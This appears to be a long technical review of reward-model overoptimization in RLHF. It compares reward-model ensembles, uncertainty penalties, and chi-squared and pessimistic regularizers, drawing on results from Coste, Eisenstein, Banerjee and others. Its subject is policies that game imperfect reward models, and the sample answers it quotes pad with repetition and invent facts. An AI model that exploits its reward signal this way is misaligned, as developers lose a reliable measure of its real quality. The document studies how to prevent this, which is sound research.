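A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed β = 0.2 to stop overoptimizing, twenty times as much as an ensemble, and this lowered its gold reward considerably. Coste and colleagues chose the β that gave each method its best final score, which was 0.01 for single models too, even though those runs still overoptimized. A KL penalty large enough to prevent overoptimization therefore lowered a single model's gold reward more than overoptimization did, while an ensemble could avoid overoptimization and keep the gains.

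The factor of twenty may overstate how much safer the ensemble is. The ensemble's combined scores may have a narrower spread than one model's scores, in which case β = 0.01 restrains an ensemble run more tightly than a single-model run. Averaging can't explain much of the factor, though, because taking the mean of five models' scores would shrink the spread by a factor of only √5, or about 2.2, even if the scores were uncorrelated.

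WCO and UWO matched or beat the single models at every β that Coste and colleagues tried, and beat them by a wide margin when β was small. This makes sense because a large KL penalty leaves the policy less opportunity to exploit any reward model. The ensembles also kept their advantage in noisy-label runs with β = 0.01 that continued for 10,000 steps. Gold reward under the ensemble rules stayed close to its best level, and Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. This would be useful even if the peak were no higher, since a developer without a gold reward model can't see when to stop. The advantage remained when the researchers raised the share of flipped labels to 35%.

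The PPO results are weaker evidence about drift than the best-of-n results, because most of them compare final gold reward at a chosen β. The curves of gold reward against KL help, but they come from policies still in training, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues object to tracing a frontier this way. Coste and colleagues also chose β by looking at final gold reward, and a developer relying on human raters would need to collect more ratings to do the same.

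### How much comes from averaging

All three ensemble rules use five reward models, but only WCO and UWO penalize uncertainty, so any advantage over a single model that the mean shares with them comes from averaging. Win rates separate the two effects better than percentage gains in gold reward, which depend on where zero falls on the gold scale. For each prompt, Coste and colleagues checked whether the ensemble's final answer had a higher gold reward than the single model's. A win rate of 50% would mean the ensemble had no advantage.

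| Reward-model size and labels | Method | Mean | WCO | UWO, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million, clean | Best-of-n | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| 44 million, noisy | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 7 million, noisy | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| 44 million, clean | PPO | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| 44 million, noisy | PPO | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
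| 7 million, noisy | PPO | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, noisy | PPO | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

The gain of up to 75% in best-of-n gold reward corresponds to a win rate of about 58% for the ensemble, so the answer chosen with a single reward model was still better on roughly two prompts in five. The win rate varied depending on which single model was used for comparison, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point for best-of-n and three for PPO.

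In best-of-n sampling, averaging accounts for most of the ensemble's advantage. With 44-million-parameter models and noisy labels, pessimism adds only half a percentage point to the mean's 57.8%, even though the mean overoptimized in this setting. With 1.3-billion-parameter models, worst-case optimization (WCO) does slightly worse than the mean.

Pessimism matters more in PPO. With the smallest reward models, the mean barely beats a single model, while UWO wins 59% of the time. With the largest, UWO leads the mean by about seven points. The gap is only three points at 44 million parameters with noisy labels, but there the mean had a KL penalty ten times as large (β = 0.1). In that comparison, the larger KL penalty made up for much of the missing uncertainty penalty.

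PPO may need pessimism more because it can move toward answers the reference policy would almost never produce. Best-of-n can only choose among answers sampled from the reference policy, and few of those may be unusual enough for one reward model's error to dominate the ensemble's average.

### Disagreement during training

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance of the five scores as PPO training went on, which shows what the uncertainty penalty was doing.

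| Labels | Variance at the start | Change under the mean rule | Change under UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Small | Grew almost threefold | Grew by a relatively small amount |
| Noisy | Much higher | Grew about 2.5 times | Grew by about 20% (λ = 0.1) |

Under the mean rule, training made the policy favor answers on which the reward models disagreed. We would expect this if some models were overrating those answers, because one very high score is enough to raise the mean. UWO removed most of the incentive to produce such answers. A KL penalty of 0.01 only slightly lowered the final variance in the reward models' scores, which suggests that its effect was different from that of the uncertainty penalty.

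UWO penalizes variance directly, so low variance under UWO does not by itself show that the answers it avoided were bad; the evidence for that is the higher gold reward. The variance is also compared by training step, and a policy that has moved less from its starting point should produce fewer unfamiliar answers and less disagreement among the reward models. Plotting variance against distance from the initial policy would show whether UWO moved the policy in a different direction or only a shorter distance.

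### Ensemble size, λ and scale

Going from three reward models to four made a noticeable difference, but four and five performed about equally well in most cases. Coste and colleagues recommend four or five and expect little benefit from adding more.

A larger ensemble also makes WCO more pessimistic, because the minimum of the scores drops as their number grows. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of five is 1.16 below it. Adding members therefore has some of the effect of raising λ, even though Coste and colleagues count WCO's lack of a coefficient as one of its main advantages.

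For UWO, a larger ensemble gives a better estimate of the variance, but five scores still give a poor one. Hahami and colleagues put the estimate's relative error at about 71% for five models, and the same formula gives 100% for three. The penalty on any single answer is therefore very rough. This may matter less in PPO, because each update combines many answers and errors in the penalty partly cancel out. Best-of-n doesn't average over answers in this way. It picks one from thousands, and can favor an answer whose variance was underestimated by chance.

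Coste and colleagues found λ = 0.5 best for best-of-n but report that most reasonable values worked well. Their code uses 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.1 in its PPO example. Hahami and colleagues use a default of λ = 1/(2β), which they derive for the case where the same coefficient governs both penalties. At β = 0.01, this gives λ = 50, far larger than either of Coste's values. If five scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, UWO would subtract 0.02 points at λ = 0.5 and 2 points at λ = 50. The good results with small penalties therefore don't show how the much larger theoretical value would perform.

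Bigger reward models and more training data both raised gold reward, and ensembles raised it further. Ensembles still helped with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, which are nearly as large as the policy. PPO improved the policy more slowly against these models, so Coste and colleagues doubled the training to 6,000 steps. The ensembles' advantage over single models was clearer in these longer runs.

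Five reward models take more compute than one, and how much more depends on their size. Five 44-million-parameter models total 220 million parameters, about a sixth of the policy's. Five 1.3-billion-parameter models total 6.5 billion, more than four times the policy's, and every sampled answer has to pass through all of them. Coste and colleagues argue that an ensemble still takes relatively little compute, because it only requires fine-tuning copies of an existing model, whereas a larger reward model requires more pretraining. That argument holds when no larger pretrained model is available. When one is, the natural comparison for five 44-million-parameter models is a single 220-million-parameter model, a size the experiment did not include.

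### What the gold model could miss

The gold reward model both labeled the training data and graded the results. This makes the experiment affordable and consistent, but an answer counts as a success even if the gold model wrongly scores it highly. The paper's sample answers suggest this is a real concern. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right one and then repeated several times that it was a major hub. The UWO policy's answer was less repetitive, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south of downtown. The WCO policy put it 43 miles away and added an invented taxi fare of about $110.

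Coste and colleagues describe the answers from WCO and UWO as strong, and they do read better than the single model's. The errors show that five small reward models did not prevent confident false statements, but not that training made the policy less accurate, since a policy this small would probably invent details under any reward. Some padding also remained. In explaining cloud computing, the UWO policy wrote five times, in nearly the same words, that users can access their data quickly.

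Coste and colleagues called for tests on other data and with larger models. A later test, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), was less favorable to WCO. It used AlpacaFarm instructions with a different gold model, built on Llama 3 8B, and TinyLlama proxies trained on 20,000 comparisons. Ordinary PPO and WCO both overoptimized early, which the paper attributes to the proxies' low accuracy with so little training data. Only the paper's own method, BSPO, kept improving in gold reward. BSPO's developers ran this comparison, but the result fits the original finding that WCO alone does not always prevent overoptimization in PPO.

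Coste and colleagues also asked whether ensembles would still help if developers kept collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this question in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using the same gold model and, for most of their proxies, the same 70-million-parameter starting point. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 new instructions. They tried several ways of using the earlier rounds, including taking the mean or the minimum of all the reward models trained so far, and pooling all the preference data to train one new model.

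Pooling the data gave a much higher gold reward than the other ways of handling it. Overoptimization shrank each round, but a little remained after the fourth, whichever options Wolf and colleagues chose. Their KL coefficient was 0.0001, a hundredth of the value that had been enough for the five-model ensembles, so their results don't show whether a somewhat larger penalty would have removed the rest.

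## How the uncertainty penalty and the KL penalty relate in theory

Coste and colleagues tuned β and λ separately. Hahami and colleagues derived their much larger default for λ, 1/(2β), from a formula that links λ to β.

They treat the reward for an answer as a probability distribution p instead of a single number. With an ensemble, p can simply give each of the k scores a probability of 1/k. An imagined adversary then replaces p with another distribution Q to make the answer look worse, but pays τ points for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

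$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \,\big\}$$

This divergence compares two distributions over the reward of one answer, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF compares two distributions over answers. The mathematics is the same, though. Define a distribution Q* that shifts p toward low rewards:

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\, e^{-r/\tau}}{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

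Solving for r and substituting it into the adversary's total gives −τ log C plus τ times the KL divergence between Q and Q*. The first term doesn't depend on Q, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when Q equals Q*. The effective reward is therefore:

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

This is called the entropic risk measure in finance. It never exceeds the mean score, and it equals the mean only when there is no uncertainty.

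### Three ensemble rules from one formula

Expanding the formula in powers of 1/τ gives the mean μ, a charge for the variance σ², and further terms:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\tau^2} - \dots$$

Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. It is negative when a few scores are unusually low. If τ is very large, the adversary can't change anything, so every term but the first vanishes and the mean rule remains.

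As τ approaches zero, the penalty for changing p vanishes, and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score. The penalty for doing this is at most τ log k, so the effective reward lies between the lowest score and τ log k above it. In the limit, the effective reward equals the lowest score, which is the WCO objective.

If p is a normal distribution, all the terms after the variance are exactly zero, which leaves the mean minus σ²/(2τ). This is UWO with λ = 1/(2τ).

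Hahami and colleagues then set τ equal to β, the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, so that λ = 1/(2β). They do this for simplicity; the derivation doesn't require it. A more general version sets τ to cβ, where c expresses how much pessimism the developer wants relative to the KL penalty.

The suspect answer from earlier shows how close UWO comes to the exact formula. Its scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 4.

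| τ | Matching λ | Probability the adversary gives −1 | Exact effective reward | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 29% | 2.78 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 97% | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | over 99.9% | −0.60 | −5 |
| 0.01 | 50 | over 99.9% | −0.98 | −197 |

At τ = 10 the two nearly agree. At τ = 1 UWO penalizes too little because it ignores the skew from the one low score. By τ = 0.25 UWO is −5, far below the lowest score in the ensemble. For this answer, UWO falls below the lowest score whenever λ exceeds 1.

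Whether −5 is absurd depends on what the five scores represent. If they are a sample from a normal distribution, much lower rewards are possible. The adversary could then lower the average reward to −13 and incur a penalty of 8 points, which is added to give a total of −5. If the five scores are the whole distribution, no adversary can push the reward below −1.

The Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty gives no reason to be pessimistic about uncertain rewards. Averaging its evidence term, exp(r/β), over an uncertain r gives an effective reward of +β log E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean reward. At β = 1, the suspect answer would score 3.78, more than its mean of 3. Pessimism comes only from choosing to guard against an adversary, which Hahami and colleagues do to prevent reward hacking.

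### Why λ is so much smaller in practice

The λ values used in practice, 0.1 to 0.5, correspond to τ between 1 and 5. At β = 0.01, where the formula gives λ = 50, these τ values correspond to c between 100 and 500.

Reward scale can't explain this gap. If every reward doubles, β has to double and λ has to halve to keep the same behavior, so the product βλ does not depend on the scale. The formula sets this product at 0.5, while λ between 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 0.01 gives a product between 0.001 and 0.005.

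Poor calibration of the ensemble could explain part of this discrepancy. The formula assumes that the ensemble's variance equals the real uncertainty about the reward, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that a hand-tuned λ may compensate for errors in that variance. For λ = 0.1 to be correct at β = 0.01, the ensemble's variance would have to be 500 times too large.

Each model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, which inflates the variance. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured this with ten scoring heads on one shared language model. On reasoning questions, the variance of the heads' scores for the preferred answer averaged 4.71, on a scale from 1 to 20. The variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers averaged only 0.09, so most of the disagreement was not about which answer was better. On chat questions,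 the figures were much closer, at 4.22 and 2.37.

Even the reasoning figures differ by a factor of only about 50. Models trained on the same comparisons can also make the same mistakes, which makes their variance too small and requires a larger λ. Hahami and colleagues add that ordinary preference labels harm calibration, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference get the same label. They suggest keeping annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error of a predicted probability.

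The normal approximation is another likely reason that λ = 50 looks so extreme. With five scores and τ = 0.01, the exact formula gives a result within 0.016 points of WCO. A developer who wanted to set τ equal to β could therefore use WCO, which performed about as well as UWO in the PPO experiments. Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal approximation as the default for small ensembles because five scores give poor estimates of the skew and later terms. That seems reasonable when τ is large, but at τ = 0.01 the approximation multiplies an already noisy variance estimate by 50. Hahami and colleagues trained no policies, so it remains untested whether setting τ equal to β helps.

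### Limiting movement on uncertain answers

UWO lowers the reward of an uncertain answer. Banerjee and colleagues leave the reward estimate unchanged and put a larger penalty on changing the probability of an uncertain answer, whether the probability rises or falls. They want to minimize the risk that training produces a policy no better than the reference policy in true reward.

For a single prompt, suppose that the new policy π has to satisfy:

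$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y h(y)\,\big(\pi(y) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)^2 \le \varepsilon$$

The weight h(y) sets the strength of the penalty for changing the probability of answer y. If ε is small enough, the best update changes each probability in proportion to (R(y) − c)/h(y), where R is the estimated reward and c is a constant that makes the changes sum to zero. Banerjee and colleagues assume that R equals the true reward plus zero-mean normal noise. The true gain from the update is a weighted sum of noisy rewards, so it is also normally distributed. The risk that it is negative depends only on the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation. If the errors on different answers are independent, that ratio is highest when h(y) equals the variance of R(y). The full theorem also covers correlated errors by using their covariance matrix as the weights.

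An invented example shows how this differs from UWO. The last three columns give the direction in which each method changes the probabilities for small ε, with equal weights for the ordinary update and UWO.

| Estimated reward | Variance | Ordinary update | UWO, λ = 0.5 | Variance-weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.67 |

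The ordinary update adds probability only to the answer with the highest estimate. UWO adds none to that answer because its variance is high, while the variance-weighted update splits the added probability equally between the top two answers.

The theorem guarantees the lowest risk among quadratic constraints of this kind, but not the highest average reward. The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that errors average zero. If every model overestimates an answer's reward by the same amount, the variance is tiny and the update moves more readily toward that answer, whereas UWO would only fail to penalize it.

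In simulated problems that met the assumptions and had between 50 and 1,000 possible answers, the variance-weighted update did no better than the reference policy in 5–7% of cases, compared with 16–19% for the ordinary update. UWO was about as risky as the ordinary update at λ = 0.1 and riskier at λ = 1. This is expected because the simulation drew the variances at random, so a high variance did not indicate a bad answer. In a separate simulation, the weighted update did worse than ignoring uncertainty when the variances were estimated from three reward models, but five were enough for it to help.

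The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models because it requires ε to be so small that no answer's probability could reach zero, and the reference policy gives some long answers a probability too small for a computer to represent. Banerjee and colleagues therefore use a substitute called RAPO, which replaces the reward with (R − c)/σ² and keeps PPO's usual KL penalty.

To test it, they trained twenty scoring heads on human preferences from AlpacaFarm. Each PPO run used one head as its reward model and the other nineteen to estimate the variance. AlpacaFarm's own reward model provided the gold reward. The table shows, for each KL limit, how often the last checkpoint within that limit was no better than the reference policy.

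| Policy | KL limit | Ordinary PPO | UWO, λ = 0.1 | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.5 nats | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8 nats | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 nats | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 nats | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

UWO was almost indistinguishable from ordinary PPO. This version of UWO subtracted the penalty from a single head's score, so it had none of the benefit of averaging. Banerjee and colleagues also took λ = 0.1 from the earlier work, which used different reward models, and this value may have been too small here. The result is evidence against reusing λ from other reward models more than against the uncertainty penalty itself.

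RAPO did much better, especially with the larger policy, but the comparison capped drift at 8 nats without equalizing it. A run that had moved only half a nat still counted, so RAPO may have reduced the risk of falling below the reference policy partly by moving less. A lower risk also doesn't necessarily mean a higher gold reward. The individual heads agreed with held-out human preferences only 58.6% of the time, so these were unusually weak reward models.

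Another version of the idea puts the variance inside the KL penalty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply each answer's log-ratio by its variance, and give this as the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta\, \sigma^2(x,y)}\right)$$

This policy needs a correction because adding 10 to every reward would change it, even though the problem stays the same. The actual solution replaces R(x,y) with R(x,y) − c(x), where c(x) makes the probabilities sum to one.

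Unlike an ordinary KL divergence, the weighted penalty can also be negative. If two answers start out equally likely and have variances of 1 and 4, moving ten percentage points of probability to the more certain one gives a penalty of about −0.25. The policy would receive a bonus for this shift, regardless of the uncertain answer's reward.

In that paper, Banerjee and colleagues trained eighty policies with each method for each pairing of a language model with a reward source. The true rewards of the variance-aware policies varied less from run to run, but a stronger KL penalty could have caused that by itself. The ordinary method multiplied the log-ratio by 1, and the variance-aware method multiplied it by the variance. With scores like those from the ten heads, whose variance was typically 4 or more, the variance-aware method's KL penalty would be much stronger on average.

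### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Ordinary reward modeling picks the single set of parameters that best fits the comparisons. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) instead keep every set of parameters that is plausible given the data and judge each policy by the set that gives it the lowest reward.

They assume that the true reward is linear, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), where φ is a known list of d features, such as a language model's final internal representation. Maximum likelihood gives an estimate θ̂. The plausible parameters form an ellipsoid around it, which is narrow in directions the comparisons tested often and wide in the others. Minimizing a policy's average reward over this ellipsoid gives:

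$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^{\top}(\bar\phi_\pi - v) - f\, \sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi - v)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\bar\phi_\pi - v)}$$

The vector φ̄ is the average of the features of the policy's answers, and Σ summarizes how the features differed between the two answers in each comparison. The factor f sets the size of the ellipsoid and shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The square root is proportional to a standard deviation, so this penalty is closer to the mean-minus-standard-deviation rule than to UWO. It is computed from φ̄, whereas the ensemble rules penalize each answer separately.

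The reference vector v corrects for the reward's arbitrary zero point. If two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives information only about the second feature, so the absolute reward of either answer stays completely uncertain. Setting v to the features of one answer removes the first feature from the calculation and leaves only the difference that the data can measure. UWO takes the variance of raw scores without this adjustment.

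Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting policy falls short of a good comparison policy by at most a constant times √(d/n) times the square-root term above, evaluated for the comparison policy. The coverage condition requires this term to stay bounded, which means the training pairs must differ in the ways that the comparison policy's average answer differs from v. The pairs don't need to cover bad policies, because the penalty already discourages moving toward answers unlike the data.

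Maximum likelihood without pessimism lacks this protection. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four answers in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 points on average, no matter how many comparisons the estimate uses. The pessimistic version's loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

This guarantee depends on the reward being linear in fixed features. When engineers train the whole network, the features change too, and Zhu and colleagues say that their algorithm may not be directly usable. The guarantee can also be very loose. If rewards can range from -5 to 5, the bound includes a factor of about 150, because when two answers differ greatly in quality, the better one is nearly always preferred, so the comparison reveals little about the size of the gap.

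### Chi-squared divergence in place of KL

For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues suggest that keeping the policy close to its starting point can act as a rough form of pessimism. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is too weak for this purpose and that chi-squared divergence is a better choice:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^{2}\right]$$

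They define it as half this amount, which only rescales its coefficient. Adding 1 to the full amount gives the *coverage coefficient* C, which is also the average of π/π_ref over the new policy's answers.

C limits how much a reward model's accuracy can deteriorate when the policy changes. If the learned reward r̂ and the true reward r share a zero point, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|\hat r - r\big| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\big|\hat r - r\big|\right] \le \sqrt{C}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big]}$$

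The last factor is the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's answers, which more training data can reduce. A penalty on chi-squared divergence is therefore a kind of uncertainty penalty that needs only one reward model.

KL divergence can stay small while C becomes very large. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to answers that the reference policy produces once in ten billion tries. The KL divergence is 0.17 nats, but C is about a million. The learned reward could be almost perfect on ordinary answers and still be badly wrong about the new policy.

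The two penalties also lead to very different optimal policies. If rewards range over R points, a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by as much as exp(R/β). Huang and colleagues' penalty, which adds chi-squared and KL divergence, limits the multiplier to roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 5 and β = 1, the limits are about 148 and 6. At β = 0.1, they are about 5 × 10²¹ and 51.

Huang and colleagues apply this to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) in the DPO formula with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). The log term, which comes from the KL penalty, only keeps every probability above zero, as the derivation requires. The weight on the KL penalty doesn't affect the guarantee. They also prove guarantees for fitting a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it under a chi-squared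 penalty.

With a suitable β, χPO falls short of any comparison policy by an amount that shrinks as √(C/n), where C is calculated for the comparison policy and n is the number of preference comparisons. The reference policy has C = 1, so with enough data χPO can't be much worse than its starting point. Best-of-64 has C of about 32, by the same percentile argument that gave its KL divergence, so the bound requires about 32 times as many comparisons for best-of-64 as for the reference policy to guarantee the same accuracy.

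This guarantee requires that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the compared answers come from the reference policy, and that rewards are bounded. The family of policies that training can reach must also include the optimal policy under the combined penalty, which nobody can check for a real language model. As in the linear case, the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β depends on the unknown C of the comparison policy, and a β chosen without knowing C gives a weaker rate of C/√n.

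*Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its chi-squared penalty on the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's answers. If both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on those answers, the proxy is ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with standard deviation √(1−ρ²). Changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √((1−ρ²)χ²), so for a positive ρ:

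$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and proxy scores are normally distributed. Best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by 1.77 standard deviations, and the formula guarantees a true gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. For best-of-32 the guaranteed gain is negative, so the true reward could fall even though the proxy is fairly good. These bounds are for the worst possible pattern of error. If the two rewards were jointly normal, best-of-32 would still raise the true reward by about 1.7 standard deviations.

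## Ensembles trained on human preferences, and the exploits they missed

An uncertainty penalty works only if reward models disagree more about the answers they score wrongly. Gleave and Irving tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They fine-tuned several copies of one pretrained language model on people's comparisons of summaries, giving each copy a new random final layer and its own random sample of the data. Because human labels are too noisy to measure a model's exact error, Gleave and Irving trained another reward model on all the comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that ranking answers by disagreement also ranked them perfectly by error.

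Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. They suggested pretraining several language models instead, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning several copies of one. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google ran that experiment. They also trained on real human preferences, whereas Coste and colleagues had used labels from a gold reward model to get their more favorable result.

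### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Versions of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and which part of the same collection of web text they were trained on. The researchers then fine-tuned every version five times for each task, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task at each size.

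They could build two kinds of five-member ensemble from these. A fine-tuning-seed ensemble contains five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, as in Coste's experiment. In a pretraining-seed ensemble, each of the five is fine-tuned from a different pretrained model.

In the first of three tasks, TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts. In the second, it writes the next reply in a conversation with a person who wants help. The reward models for both tasks learned from human comparisons. In the third, the policy must summarize news articles without contradicting them. The reward models for this task learned from a public dataset about whether one text follows from another. They score each summary on its own, so their scores have a fixed zero point, unlike those of models trained on comparisons.

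No human raters evaluated the results. The main gold reward came from T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same data as the proxies. On held-out TL;DR comparisons, it matched human preferences 79.5% of the time, against 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter proxies. On the dialogue task, the figures were 71.5% and 69.2%, so T5-XXL was hardly more accurate there than the proxies it was used to evaluate.

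Eisenstein and colleagues worried that T5-XXL would share the proxies' mistakes, so they added a second evaluator that had not been trained on the comparisons. They showed PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google language model, one answer from the trained policy and one from the reference policy, and asked which was better. They asked eight times in each order and took the majority vote. This required a lot of compute, so they did it only for policies that used the largest reward models.

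### Equal accuracy, different choices

The 25 reward models for each task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, the standard deviation of their accuracy on TL;DR was only 0.8 percentage points, and it was at most 1.2 points across all tasks and model sizes.

The differences appeared once the reward models chose answers. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored that summary with other reward models. The table shows how much higher each scoring model rated the chosen summary than an average one.

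| Reward-model size | The model that chose | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

As with any selection by proxy reward, the reward model used to choose a summary tends to score it too highly. At 3 billion parameters, reward models with a different pretraining seed from the one used for selection gave the chosen summary 76% of the gain that the selecting model gave it. Those with the same pretraining seed gave it 89%, so they shared some of the errors that had inflated its score. The gap remained with larger reward models.

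Two 3-billion-parameter models with different pretraining seeds picked the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two models that shared a pretraining seed. Random picks would match about 6% of the time.

Reinforcement learning widened these differences. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against single reward models, sampled five summaries per post at regular intervals, and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings diverged as training continued, especially when the KL penalty was small and when the two models had different pretraining seeds. Disagreement within an ensemble therefore increases as the policy drifts, at least on average.

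### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling used n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for dialogue, so every method had a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 3.2 nats in the first task and 2.5 in the second. The win rates below are the percentage of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the chosen answer above the reference policy's answer. They are not comparable with Coste's win rates, which compared ensembles with a single reward model.

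| Task | Reward-model size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| TL;DR | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| TL;DR | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
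| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

Averaging five fine-tuning seeds helped a little in every row, and averaging five pretraining seeds helped roughly twice as much in most rows. PaLM 2's ratings for the largest reward models were similar, with both kinds of ensemble ranking above single models in both tasks. Pretraining seeds also ranked significantly above fine-tuning seeds on TL;DR, but there was no significant difference between them in dialogue.

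The minimum (the WCO rule) did worse than the mean in five of the six rows, and in those five it was the worst of the four rules the researchers tried on pretraining-seed ensembles. It beat the mean only for the smallest reward models on TL;DR, where subtracting one standard deviation from the mean did better still, at 73.1%. Eisenstein and colleagues think high variance may be a bigger problem for small models. In dialogue, the minimum of five small models with different fine-tuning seeds had a win rate of 72.5%, slightly below that of a single model.

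One likely reason is that the minimum keeps all the random error of a single score, whereas the mean cancels part of the error in all five. Taking the minimum is worth the extra noise only when the lowest score is more informative than the other four. In Coste's best-of-n experiments, pessimism also added little to averaging.

These results also allow a comparison that Coste's experiment lacked, between an ensemble and one larger model. Five 770-million-parameter models have 3.9 billion parameters in total, somewhat more than a single 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model and the pretraining-seed ensemble were practically tied on TL;DR, at 85.3% and 85.0%, but the ensemble was ahead in dialogue, 79.2% to 77.9%. Five 220-million-parameter models did worse than a single 770-million-parameter model on both tasks, by seven points on TL;DR, despite having more parameters in total. A developer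 who can get a larger pretrained model should probably try it before building an ensemble of small ones.

### Why each policy trained to convergence

A fair comparison under reinforcement learning requires a frontier. Coste and colleagues traced theirs by following a single run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of β, ran each for 20,000 steps, and kept only the last checkpoint. They used five values between 0.01 and 0.5 for TL;DR and up to seven between 0.01 and 0.3 for dialogue.

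They object to measuring KL divergence during training because the policy has not finished learning. A policy that maximizes proxy reward minus β times its KL divergence has the highest proxy reward possible at that divergence. If another policy had the same divergence and a higher proxy reward, it would score higher on the penalized objective, so the first policy would not be the maximum. A policy partway through training may not have the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence.

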